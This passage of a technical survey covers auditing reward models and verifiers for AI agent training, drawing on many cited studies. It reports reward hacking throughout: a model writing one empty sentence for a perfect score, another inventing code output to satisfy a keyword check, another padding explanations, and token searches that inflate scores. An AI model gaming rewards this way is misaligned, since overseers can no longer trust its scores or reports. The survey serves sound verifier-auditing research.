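The results fit this explanation closely. Under the full set, 13.92% of worst-case edits succeeded when the original carried the 0.8 penalty, and 0.22% when it did not. An auditor who tested only flawless originals would hardly have noticed the problem. The average margin would not have revealed it either, since the full set lowers the reward a lot for most edited copies and fails on a few.

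The list-based penalty also takes reward away from agents that find good evidence outside the benchmark's list of supporting passages, because it treats that list as complete. This is the main reason the full set penalized about a quarter of the trajectories that followed all the citation and search rules.

The gap appeared in HotpotQA trajectories from each of four models. Between 10.6% and 19.6% of worst-case edits succeeded under the base reward, none succeeded with the single penalty added, and between 4.7% and 8.4% succeeded with the full set.

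### Training on the repaired reward

A reward that ranks edited pairs correctly may still make little difference in training if agents rarely commit the violation. Liu and colleagues trained one agent with the base reward and another with the base reward plus the unretrieved-passage penalty, then compared them on 256 new questions from each of the three benchmarks. Both agents had the same starting point, the same training questions and about 5 million generated tokens each for training.

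With the penalty, citation precision was 2.02 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.46 to 3.56), and the share of supporting passages that the agent cited was 1.46 points higher (0.33 to 2.64). Liu and colleagues had also required in advance that the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy stay above −2 points on each benchmark. The results on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA met this criterion, but the result on MuSiQue did not, with a change of −0.78 points (−3.52 to 1.95). The data therefore cannot rule out a loss of more than 2 points on MuSiQue, though they don't show that the penalty harmed accuracy there.

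The agent trained on the base reward never cited an unretrieved passage in 3,840 test trajectories, and the agent trained with the penalty did so seven times. These numbers are too small to show that the violation became more common, but they are no evidence that the penalty taught the agent to avoid it.

It had little chance to, because the detector was active in only 18 of 58,368 training trajectories. These fell into seven groups of attempts at the same question. In two of the seven, the penalty had no effect on the advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so if all eight attempts commit the violation, each reward and the mean drop by 1.2, and the advantages stay the same. Liu and colleagues explain both cases this way, but at least one must have another cause. Two full groups would account for 16 of the 18 trajectories, leaving only two for the other five groups, which need at least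 one each.

The penalty changed the advantages in only five of about 7,300 groups, so it alone is unlikely to have improved citation precision by 2 points. Part of the gain may be chance, because each reward had only one training run and the reported intervals cover the variation between questions but not between runs. The audit of the scores is much stronger evidence than the training comparison.

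### Do step scores follow style or logic?

Citations and database records follow fixed rules, so a program can make edits that break a specific rule. A trained process reward model has no such rules to inspect, and auditors usually want to know whether it rewards sound reasoning or text that only looks sound. They can test this by making some edits that change only the style and others that change only the logic.

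In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit to mathematical solutions and scored the solutions with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. A language model wrote and checked the edits, and people reviewed pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5. A solution's score is its lowest step score under the Qwen model and its last step score under the Skywork model. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

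| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unfounded assumption in a step | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
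| No question at all | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs passed the style tests but were uneven on logic. Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 on average when a step contained an unfounded assumption. Qwen's score barely changed when the question was missing, even though nobody can judge whether a solution is right without knowing the problem.

Averages also hide ties. For the unfounded assumption, Qwen's score changes clustered near −1 and near 0, and the solutions with changes near 0 kept their high scores. A count of ties would have been more informative than the mean. The result for unrelated questions is doubtful because the paper's text and averages disagree. According to the text, Skywork's scores mostly dropped by about 0.8 while Qwen's stayed high, but by the paper's averages, Qwen's drop was larger.

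Tiwari and colleagues then used the edits to analyze a small language model they had trained on competition problems, with a smaller Skywork PRM as its only reward. The PRM's scores rose above 0.8 during training, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. Rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the score to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but accuracy was too low for correct solutions to explain it.

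This result should make an auditor cautious about concluding that style barely affects a PRM's scores. Rewording ordinary solutions changed Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average, while rewording the trained model's solutions changed them by 0.17. The PRMs differed in size, which may explain part of the gap. But a model in training can also learn to use phrases the PRM overvalues, which may be rare in ordinary solutions, so it makes sense to repeat the style edits on trajectories from late in training.

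With the Qwen PRM as the reward, training went wrong in another way. The model learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so it earned a perfect score.

### Formatting

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layout of a trajectory's steps also affects its score. They inserted steps that restate or recheck earlier ones, reordered steps that do not depend on each other, or added words that express confidence. None of these edits should affect whether a solution is correct. The table shows how often each edit raised a solution's score by more than a tenth across 4,687 solutions, some correct and some deliberately corrupted.

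| PRM | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The Qwen PRM, whose scores had hardly moved when Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording, was the most sensitive to padding. Part of the explanation may be how the step scores become one number. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and an edit adds $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the overall average changes by

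$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r)$$

Suppose the six steps of a solution average 0.6 and someone adds two restatements that score 0.9 each. The average rises by 2/8 × 0.3, or 0.075, to 0.675, which is enough to count in the table. Restating something true is easy, so such steps can score well without contributing anything. If the solution's score were that of its lowest step, as in the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, the two restatements could not raise it unless they also changed the scores of the other steps. An auditor therefore has to test the PRM together with the rule that combines its scores. The problem extends beyond benchmarks because agents can learn to add or merge steps when doing so raises their reward.

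The RLHFlow PRM looks the most robust, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness to begin with. A scorer that returned the same number for everything would pass every test of harmless edits, so these tests are informative only when combined with tests of edits that should lower the score.

Reordering also damaged the reasoning more often than the other edits did. Annotators found damage in 11.3% of the reordered solutions they sampled, compared with 3.6% for restated steps and 1.1% for confident wording. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found, but the annotators examined only 500 edited solutions, so some damaged ones probably remain.

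Where a trajectory is split into steps can also affect the reward. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that many PRMs split text at line breaks or other fixed markers, and may score a valid step lower because of where the split falls. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) recommends scoring solutions both with and without an explicit closing statement of the answer, because a PRM may be rewarding steps for agreeing with that statement. Moving the step boundaries and removing the closing statement are both easy edits to add to an audit.

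The most important formatting test for an agent keeps the format perfect and makes the content wrong. A tool call can be valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and still name the wrong tool. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated 500 incorrect tool calls in each of several runs and gave them to a deliberately weak verifier, then added checks one at a time. The weakest version checked only for the required fields and accepted 87.4% of the incorrect calls. Checking the tool's name lowered the acceptance rate to 74.8%, and checking the argument values lowered it to 37.4%. Rules against extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text then lowered it to 24.8%, 12.4% and finally zero.

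All of these calls were incorrect, so the test cannot show whether the strictest version also rejects correct ones. Ray ran into the same limitation with an existing open-source validator, which accepted none of 80 incorrect calls but had failed to parse any of them. Scoring the unedited original alongside each edit guards against this, because a scorer that rejects everything will wrongly reject the originals too.

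For some format rewards, the auditor can work out the result in advance. The process-discipline component in *ARCHER* doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so its margin is zero for an edit that only changes the answer from right to wrong. The complete reward may still fall, depending on its other terms.

### When the edit changes more than intended

A program that swaps one citation changes nothing else, but a language model told to remove confident phrases from a step may also correct typos and tidy the layout. The margin then includes the effect of all these changes.

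*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a step twice to remove the bias that arises when a rewrite changes more than the intended attribute. Suppose a step with confident wording and several typos scores 0.60, and the scorer adds 0.20 for confidence and 0.10 for clean spelling. A language model rewrites the step in neutral language and also fixes the typos, so the score becomes 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50. Comparing this with the original suggests that confidence is worth only 0.10. The model then rewrites the neutral version to sound confident again. The typos are already gone, so the score rises to 0.70, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 0.20.

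The correction works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and if those changes add to the score independently of the feature under test. Neither condition is guaranteed. If the rewriter shortens a step when it removes confident phrases and lengthens it when it puts them back, the effects of confidence and length are still mixed together. The 43% figure from Tiwari and colleagues comes from a single rewrite, so it may include such side effects.

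Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, edit the PRM's internal state instead of rewriting the text. They began with a step that scored 0.973 despite the impossible requirement that a number be at least 5 and at most −5. They looked for internal features that were more active on wrong but highly scored steps than on others, set those features to a range of values, and averaged the resulting scores. This lowered the scores of the wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and left ordinary steps almost unchanged. The effect is small next to a score of 0.973, but using the adjusted scores to choose between solutions raised average accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 57.3% to 60.2%. The drawback for auditors is that a change to an internal feature is much harder to inspect than a change to a sentence.

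### Violations that nobody thought to plant

These tests cover only the edits someone thought of. Even within one type of edit, the result depends on how many variants the auditor tries. When Liu and colleagues used a standard search algorithm to find unretrieved passages, 4.38% of edits succeeded with one candidate per trajectory, and 13.74% with the best of sixteen. In Mohammadi's experiment, one fault was an invented promise at the end of the agent's reply. The step-checking judge caught one wording in all eight cases and the other three wordings in one of 42 cases. If Mohammadi had tested only the first wording, the judge would have looked reliable.

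A repair has the same limits as the test that prompted it. Abrich ran the improved AppWorld tests on 13 archived agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one run, the agent had to add songs to a queue and also started playing music without being asked. Both versions of the tests accepted this run, because the new assertion only counts songs in the queue.

An automatic search can find edits that a person would not. Tiwari and colleagues used a PRM's gradients to search for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions, whether or not the sequences make sense. For the small Skywork PRM, a 100-token sequence raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions not used in the search. The same method raised the larger Skywork PRM's score only from 0.320 to 0.377, and it lowered the Qwen PRM's score. A failed search is weak evidence of safety, though, because the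 Qwen PRM still gave a perfect score to an empty opening sentence.

Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Mohammadi let a language model do the support work itself, and a rule checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. A step-checking judge caught six of them, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the model looked up the order and then stopped, sending a reply that sounded like a resolution, a pattern that didn't occur in the planted faults.

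One remedy is to use mistakes that a model actually makes. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) starts from a correct history of tool calls, has an agent propose the next action, and keeps the proposal as an error if its tool or main arguments differ from those of the reference action. The reference and the proposal still differ in a single step. But a different action can often be right too, so an auditor has to confirm that each proposal is worse than the reference before counting a high score for it as a failure.

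## Experiments where the true step reward can be computed

An auditor who plants faults in a trajectory learns only how the scorer treats those faults. Human labels cover more, but annotators sometimes disagree. In a few artificial settings, such as small games and access rules with a limited number of cases, a program can compute the correct score for everything the agent does. Researchers can then measure a verifier's error, train an agent on the flawed verifier, and track the true score during training. Moya and colleagues proved that the flawed verifier's own verdicts could not reveal the true score.

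### Step oracles for three games

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku, Minesweeper and Tic-Tac-Toe. An oracle gave each move a reward of 1 or 0.

Each Sudoku puzzle has a single solution, and a move earns 1 if its digit matches that solution. The oracle is an answer key, which is harmless here because every correct way of solving the puzzle leads to the same grid. However, it checks only the digit, not the deduction behind it, so an agent that narrows a cell to two candidates and guesses will earn the reward about half the time.

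In Minesweeper, the player opens cells while avoiding hidden mines, guided by numbers that count the mines next to each open cell. The oracle lists every arrangement of mines that fits the numbers so far and computes the risk of each cell:

$$P(\text{mine}) = \frac{\text{fitting arrangements with a mine in this cell}}{\text{all fitting arrangements}}$$

If eight mine arrangements fit the visible board and two of them have a mine in a given cell, that cell's risk is 0.25. An agent earns a reward of 1 for opening a cell with the lowest risk or flagging a cell that must contain a mine. When every cell carries some risk, the agent can open the safest one, hit a mine and lose the game, but still earn 1 for the move. An outcome reward would penalize this sound decision because the game was lost.

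For Tic-Tac-Toe, the oracle uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates each move's value by simulating how the game could continue. The move with the highest estimate receives a reward of 1.

Some of these oracles are more exact than others. Several Tic-Tac-Toe moves are often equally good, and an oracle that rewards only the move with the highest estimate will probably give most of them a reward of 0. The Minesweeper probabilities are exact, but the safest cell is not always the best one to open, because a slightly riskier cell may reveal more.

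Yuan and colleagues compared the step oracles with an outcome reward for the whole game and with a rollout-based progress reward estimated from 100 continuations per position. The Tic-Tac-Toe column gives the average score against a strong opponent; the best possible score is 0.

| Training reward | Tic-Tac-Toe, moving first / second | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | −0.31 / −0.35 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
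| Outcome only | −0.18 / −0.21 | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Rollout-based | −0.11 / −0.20 | 34.7% | 2.3% |
| Step oracle | −0.09 / −0.11 | 56.3% | 10.4% |

The step oracle did best everywhere, while the rollout-based reward did worse than the outcome reward on both puzzles. Noise in the rollout estimates is a likely reason. If 4% of continuations succeed, the difference between two estimates from 100 continuations each has a standard error of about 0.03, nearly as large as the success rate.

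The size of the oracle's advantage is less certain. Each figure comes from 300 games, so its 8-point lead over the outcome reward in Sudoku is about two standard errors. The reported spreads also measure variation across repeated evaluations of one trained model, not across training runs.

Yuan and colleagues explain the advantage of step rewards with a simple model. Suppose a game takes $T$ moves, each move is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and the agent wins only if every move is right. If one parameter controls $p$ for every move, the average update from the outcome reward is $p^{T-1}$ times the update from step rewards. The Sudoku puzzles in these experiments have 40 blank cells, so with $p = 0.95$ the outcome update is $0.95^{39}$, or 14%, of the step update, and with $p = 0.9$ it is under 2%. The model leaves out GRPO's normalization, which makes up for some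 of this loss by scaling up the rare successes.

### Transfer, and an oracle that did harm

The trained models also improved slightly on tasks they weren't trained on. Across seven general reasoning benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 60.9%. Models trained with step oracles averaged between 62.2% and 62.6%, and no model trained with either alternative exceeded 61.5%. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where Sudoku training raised accuracy from 43.1% to 50.2%. This benchmark accounts for 1.0 point of that model's 1.4-point average gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that eliminating digits in Sudoku resembles eliminating wrong answer options.

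The gains on agent tasks are harder to separate from chance. Success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, rose from 24.2% to 28.6% after Minesweeper training, but repeated evaluations of the same model varied by more than two points. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the best model completed 2.2% of purchases, up from 1.4% before training.

Yuan and colleagues then weakened the Tic-Tac-Toe oracle. With 1,000 simulations per move instead of 10,000, the trained model scored −0.13 moving first and −0.15 moving second, almost as good as before. With 100 simulations, the step rewards were so poor that training made the model play worse than it had untrained. It scored −0.48 and −0.52, and its average on the general benchmarks fell to 58.5%.

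They also prove that a verifier's errors bias the average update by at most $G\bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of moves it scores wrongly and $G$ is the largest gradient a single move can produce. The bound doesn't show how many errors would make training harmful. The experiment doesn't either, because it varied the number of simulations and not the error rate itself.

### Why the error rate is not enough

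The same number of verifier errors can have very different effects on training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately faulty verifiers. These verifiers score final answers, not steps, but a program can compute every correct answer, so the true accuracy can be measured throughout training.

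Moderate random errors only slowed training. A verifier that rejected correct answers in one format also only slowed it, because the model learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to start with that word. It still did most of its arithmetic correctly, but it stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python code and make up the output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero.

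In another comparison, a verifier accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. Training plateaued when the verifier accepted them on both sides of the correct answer but collapsed when it accepted them on only one side, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer errors. An auditor therefore needs to know which outputs the verifier overrates and whether the agent can learn to produce them.

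### Access policies with a known reason for every decision

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* extends this approach from answers to reasons. Its experiments use access policies, which are rules for allowing or blocking an AI agent's tool calls. Each call has ten features, such as the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the data include credentials. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute the decision for every one.

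*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) lists the nine rules of one such policy, GlassGate. One of them blocks the payment tool unless the session has elevated authentication. If an agent tries to transfer money in an ordinary session, the policy will block the call whatever the other eight features are, so the tool and the authentication level form a sufficient set. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. To find these reasons, the oracle tests all 1,024 possible sets of features. For each set, it holds those features fixed, tries every combination of values for the others and checks whether the decision ever changes.

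The model being trained sees the call, the policy and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A program extracts the set $E$ of features that the explanation cites. The exact reward is based on precision $P$ and recall $Q$:

$$P = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|E|}, \qquad Q = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

Here $m$ is a minimal sufficient reason, and $R$ contains every feature that appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason. Excessive length and stating the wrong decision also lower the reward.

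In one explanation from late in training, the policy blocked an intern's email because of eight features: the intern's role, the lack of authentication, the read-only scope, the email tool, the personal data, the credentials, the public web address and two earlier violations. Only three of these matter, so precision is 3/8, or 0.375. Recall is 1, so $F_1$ is 0.75/1.375, or about 0.55. A sufficiency check gives the same explanation 1.00, because the eight features include the decisive three and are therefore enough to determine the decision. An explanation citing only those three would score 1 on both $F_1$ and the sufficiency check.

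The exact reward measures faithfulness, the researchers' term for whether an explanation matches the policy's true reasons. It does not show how the model arrived at the explanation. Each task also has only one output, so the reward scores the reasons given in a single step and does not divide credit among the steps of a long trajectory.

### Selection error

The researchers built seven types of flawed verifier, each with a single fault:

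- **Outcome-only** checks only whether the explanation states the right decision.
- **Sufficiency** checks how far the cited features settle the decision.
- **Recall-only** uses $Q$ and ignores precision.
- **Extraction noise** randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited.
- **Coarse taxonomy** treats related features, such as personal data and credentials, as the same.
- **Stale policy** is missing one rule.
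- **LLM judge** uses a language model to decide which features the explanation cites.

They tested the verifiers before any training, on artificial explanations whose true rewards were known. Some cited exactly the right features, others cited half of them, all ten, none, or only irrelevant ones, and some stated the wrong decision. The main measure is selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two texts:

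$$s = \Pr\big[\tilde V(x^-) > \tilde V(x^+)\big] + \tfrac12 \Pr\big[\tilde V(x^-) = \tilde V(x^+)\big]$$

where $\tilde V$ is the flawed verifier, $x^-$ is the text with the lower true reward and $x^+$ the one with the higher. A tie counts as half an error, whereas *HERALD* counts it as a full failure.

An auditor can calculate the same measure for the date parser. Take four edits at step 4, from best to worst: a full repair, an honest repair of two of the three failures, no change, and hard-coded answers for two test dates. A verifier that scores edits by the fraction of failing tests that now pass gives them 1, 0.67, 0 and 0.67. It scores the honest and hard-coded edits equally, which counts as 0.5 of an error, and scores the hard-coded edit above no change, which counts as a full error. Across the six pairs of edits, its selection error is (0.5 + 1)/6, or 0.25.

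On the access policies, the outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because most good and bad explanations state the same correct decision. The sufficiency verifier had an error of 0.208 because it does not penalize irrelevant citations, and the recall-only verifier had an error of 0.132. Randomly changing 5% of the citations gave an error of 0.043. Removing the most influential rule changed 10% of all decisions but gave an error of 0.042, so a verifier can be wrong about many decisions and still rank most explanations correctly.

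The researchers also recorded the direction of the errors. A verifier is optimistic if its scores are too high on average, and pessimistic if they are too low.

### Training on a flawed verifier

The training runs started from a 4-billion-parameter model with a faithfulness of 0.731 on 96 test cases from policies it had never trained on. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per step. The table shows the true faithfulness at the end of each run, with two values where the researchers used two random seeds. The selection errors differ slightly from those above because they come from a second test, on the policies used for training.

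| Verifier used for training | Selection error | Average score error | Steps without an update | Final true faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11; 24 | 0.838; 0.905 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |
| Stale policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16; 4 | 0.875; 0.840 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9; 12 | 0.844; 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0; 0 | 0.678; 0.648 |
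| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68; 51 | 0.667; 0.639 |

The exact reward raised faithfulness to a mean of 0.871. With the sufficiency verifier, faithfulness fell to 0.667 in the first run, while the verifier's score was 0.940. The model hacked the reward by padding its explanations with extra features, raising the number cited from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. A model that is unsure which features matter is more likely to include the right ones if it cites more, and the verifier doesn't penalize extra ones. The explanations also became shorter, so a limit on length would not have caught the problem.

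The stale-policy verifier did little harm even though its scores were far too low. Under GRPO, a verifier that scores every explanation 0.3 too low produces the same updates as an accurate one. Similarly, the researchers expected the model to exploit the LLM judge because its scores were too high at the start of training, but the judge's low selection error predicted the outcome better. That result comes from one run with one judge.

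Outcome-only training failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. In 137 of 150 steps, all eight explanations received the same reward, so there was no update. The task partly caused this failure, because the prompt includes the decision. An outcome reward for a difficult repair would not reach its maximum so quickly.

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied chess, where the outcome is hard to get right. They trained models to list candidate moves, state a win rate for each and choose one, and checked these claims against a strong chess engine. When the reward covered only the chosen move and the output format, one model's accuracy rose from 21.2% to 53.4%, but the share of answers in which it chose the move it had given the highest win rate fell from 96.1% to 72.1%. For another model, this share fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. Adding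 rewards for correct claims raised the share to about 98% in both models and left accuracy about the same.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics. Outcome training raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of final answers that matched the model's own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With rewards for the intermediate claims, accuracy was 76.3% and 88.9% of final answers matched the reasoning. In both domains, the process reward improved the reasoning but hardly changed accuracy, so an auditor who measured only accuracy would have missed the improvement.

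### Are optimistic verifiers worse?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* summarizes the training results in a formula for damage, meaning the faithfulness lost compared with training on the exact reward:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that produced an update. The fitted value of $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula predicts damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. The formula is less accurate for outcome-only training, where it predicts 0.07 and the actual damage was 0.16.

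The researchers conclude that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reaches the updates. In these runs, however, the sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise verifier had similar selection errors and did about the same total damage (0.20 and 0.23 for sufficiency, 0.19 and 0.22 for noise). The sufficiency verifier looks worse when damage is measured this way only because it did its damage in fewer updates.

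Repeating the experiments in different software supports the conclusion more directly. In two runs, the sufficiency verifier reduced performance by 0.083 and 0.093, while the 15% noise verifier reduced it by only 0.018 and 0.012. Recall-only, which is also optimistic, reduced it by 0.122.

The harm from noise also depends on the training method. An earlier version of the training code used a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of an update. With 15% noise, faithfulness in that version fell to 0.083, though the test had only eight cases.

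### What replicated

Repeating the experiment with two base models and several numerical settings produced the same kinds of failure. The sufficiency verifier again led to padding, and outcome-only training soon provided little learning signal. The stale policy and coarse taxonomy again did little harm. The sufficiency verifier reduced faithfulness in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

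The size of the loss did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For one configuration, the formula predicted 0.311, but the researchers measured 0.084. Their tests showed that neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. An auditor can therefore use selection error as a warning that a verifier is dangerous, but these results do not support using it to predict how much damage the verifier will do.

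The check on random seeds was also fairly weak. All seven pairs of runs agreed within two standard errors, but that margin was about 0.08, as large as most of the effects. For example, the two outcome-only runs passed even though their losses were 0.019 and 0.094.

The training results cover one type of task. The models have about 4 billion parameters because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the hardware. In the original experiments, the outcome-only, recall-only and LLM-judge results each come from a single run, as do the results for two of the three noise levels.

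The researchers also tried 14 public access policies from real software. The verifier test gave similar results before training, with selection errors of 0.488 for outcome-only and 0.165 for sufficiency. But the true reasons in these policies usually involve only one or two features, and the untrained model already scored 0.759. Even training on the exact reward produced no update in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage.

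The model that had learned to pad its explanations kept doing so on the real policies, yet it had the highest average $F_1$ of the six models tested (0.779), with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of only 0.702. When there are few features to choose from, padding lowers $F_1$ only a little. If three of five features matter, citing all five earns 0.75, while citing only one of the three earns 0.50. An exactly computed reward can still favor padding, so an auditor should look at precision and recall separately.

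## Experiments with scorers that are shown the answer

Programs can compute exact step rewards only for small games and finite rule sets, but many other tasks come with a known answer or a reference solution. Self-distillation uses these to assign credit to every token an agent writes. A model, called the student, attempts the problem without help. The teacher, a copy of the same model with the solution in its prompt, only computes how probable each of the student's tokens is, given that prompt. Because the answer is in the teacher's prompt, a search of the agent's workspace for answer keys would not find it. The method dates from early 2026, and in their critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) already count more than two hundred works on it.

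The credit for a token is

$$d_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the problem, $c$ is the privileged information, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student wrote before it. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.2 under the student, its credit is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is 0.05, the credit is about −1.4. Some versions compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the student chose.

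OPRL's implicit step reward is also a log-ratio between two models, but one of them has learned from the outcomes of many attempts. In these experiments, the two models differ only in their prompts.

### What the credit would mean with an ideal teacher

There is a good theoretical reason to hope that this number measures progress. Suppose the teacher predicted each token exactly as the student would in those of its attempts that succeed. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, use Bayes' rule to derive what the credit would then be:

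$$\log\frac{\pi^+(y \mid h)}{\pi(y \mid h)} = \log\frac{V(h, y)}{V(h)}$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the ideal teacher, $h$ is the problem and the text so far, and $V$ is the student's chance of eventual success. A credit of 1.1 would mean that the token tripled this chance, for example from 0.25 to 0.75. This credit is a progress reward on a logarithmic scale, and computing it requires no continuations.

Unlike this ideal teacher, a model with a solution pasted into its prompt can change its predictions because it copies phrases from the solution, adopts its notation or stops considering alternatives. An equally good repair of the date parser can then lose credit because it is written differently from the maintainers' patch, and a bad edit can gain credit because it uses the patch's variable names. Scoring edits by their resemblance to the patch has the same problem.

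Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, plotted the credit for each token of a completely correct mathematical solution. When the teacher's prompt included the reference solution, almost every token got negative credit because the reference reached the same answer by a different route. The credit may therefore show only how likely a token is according to a model that has the answer, and experiments are needed to determine when it shows more than that.

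### Training on solutions written with the answer in view

When a model can't solve a problem, developers often follow an older practice of giving it the answer, asking for reasoning that leads there, and training on the result. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing the answer affects reasoning. They had Qwen3-8B write two solutions to each of 935 mathematics problems, one with the answer in the prompt and a request to reach it, and one without. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

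The copy trained on the answer-blind solutions scored 95.1% on the MATH-500 benchmark, about the same as the original model (95.2%). The copy trained on the answer-shown solutions scored 78.9%, which is 16.2 points lower. The gap between the two copies was zero on the easiest problems and 27.2 points on AIME, a much harder competition. Training on answer-blind solutions shortened to the length of the answer-shown ones still gave 95.0%, so length does not explain the gap.

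Most of the drop came from telling the model to reach the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the drop shrank to 4.3 points, and under two more neutral instructions it was 1.3 and 0.7 points. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the solutions written with the answer shown, compared with 26.6% of those written without it. Lee and colleagues trained a model on only the answer-shown solutions that stated the answer this early, and it scored 64.2%. When they deleted the line where each solution first stated the answer and trained again, the score rose to 88.8%.

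This experiment used supervised training on whole solutions, with no step rewards, so it doesn't show that token credit does the same harm. Every solution in both sets passed a check of the final answer, so such a check can't detect the problem. An auditor also has reason to read the teacher's prompt word for word, because the same answer did very different amounts of damage depending on the sentence next to it. The effect seems to occur only on tasks that require a derivation. Lee and colleagues found a loss of 9.5 points on a programming benchmark but none on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science.

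### Where in the attempt the credit falls

If the credit measured progress, it would be largest at the steps that decide the attempt. Li, Hong and Lan measured its average size per token, ignoring the sign, in attempts by Qwen3-8B. When the teacher had only the answer to an AIME problem, the average was 0.039, enough to move a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.208. On a benchmark with full worked solutions, it was 0.90, enough to move the same token to 0.49. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 23-fold gap. With only the answer, the small signal appeared mainly near the end, where the student states its result.

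They explain this by the limited information in an answer. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so it carries at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (units like bits, but using the natural logarithm). Spread over about 500 tokens, that is 0.014 nats per token. The limit holds on average over possible answers and doesn't cap a model's reaction to any one prompt, so it supports the measurement but can't replace it.

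Credit on the last few tokens mostly repeats the outcome reward, because a teacher that is shown the answer assigns high probability to the right number and low probability to a wrong one. The answer alone provides almost no information for scoring the earlier steps.

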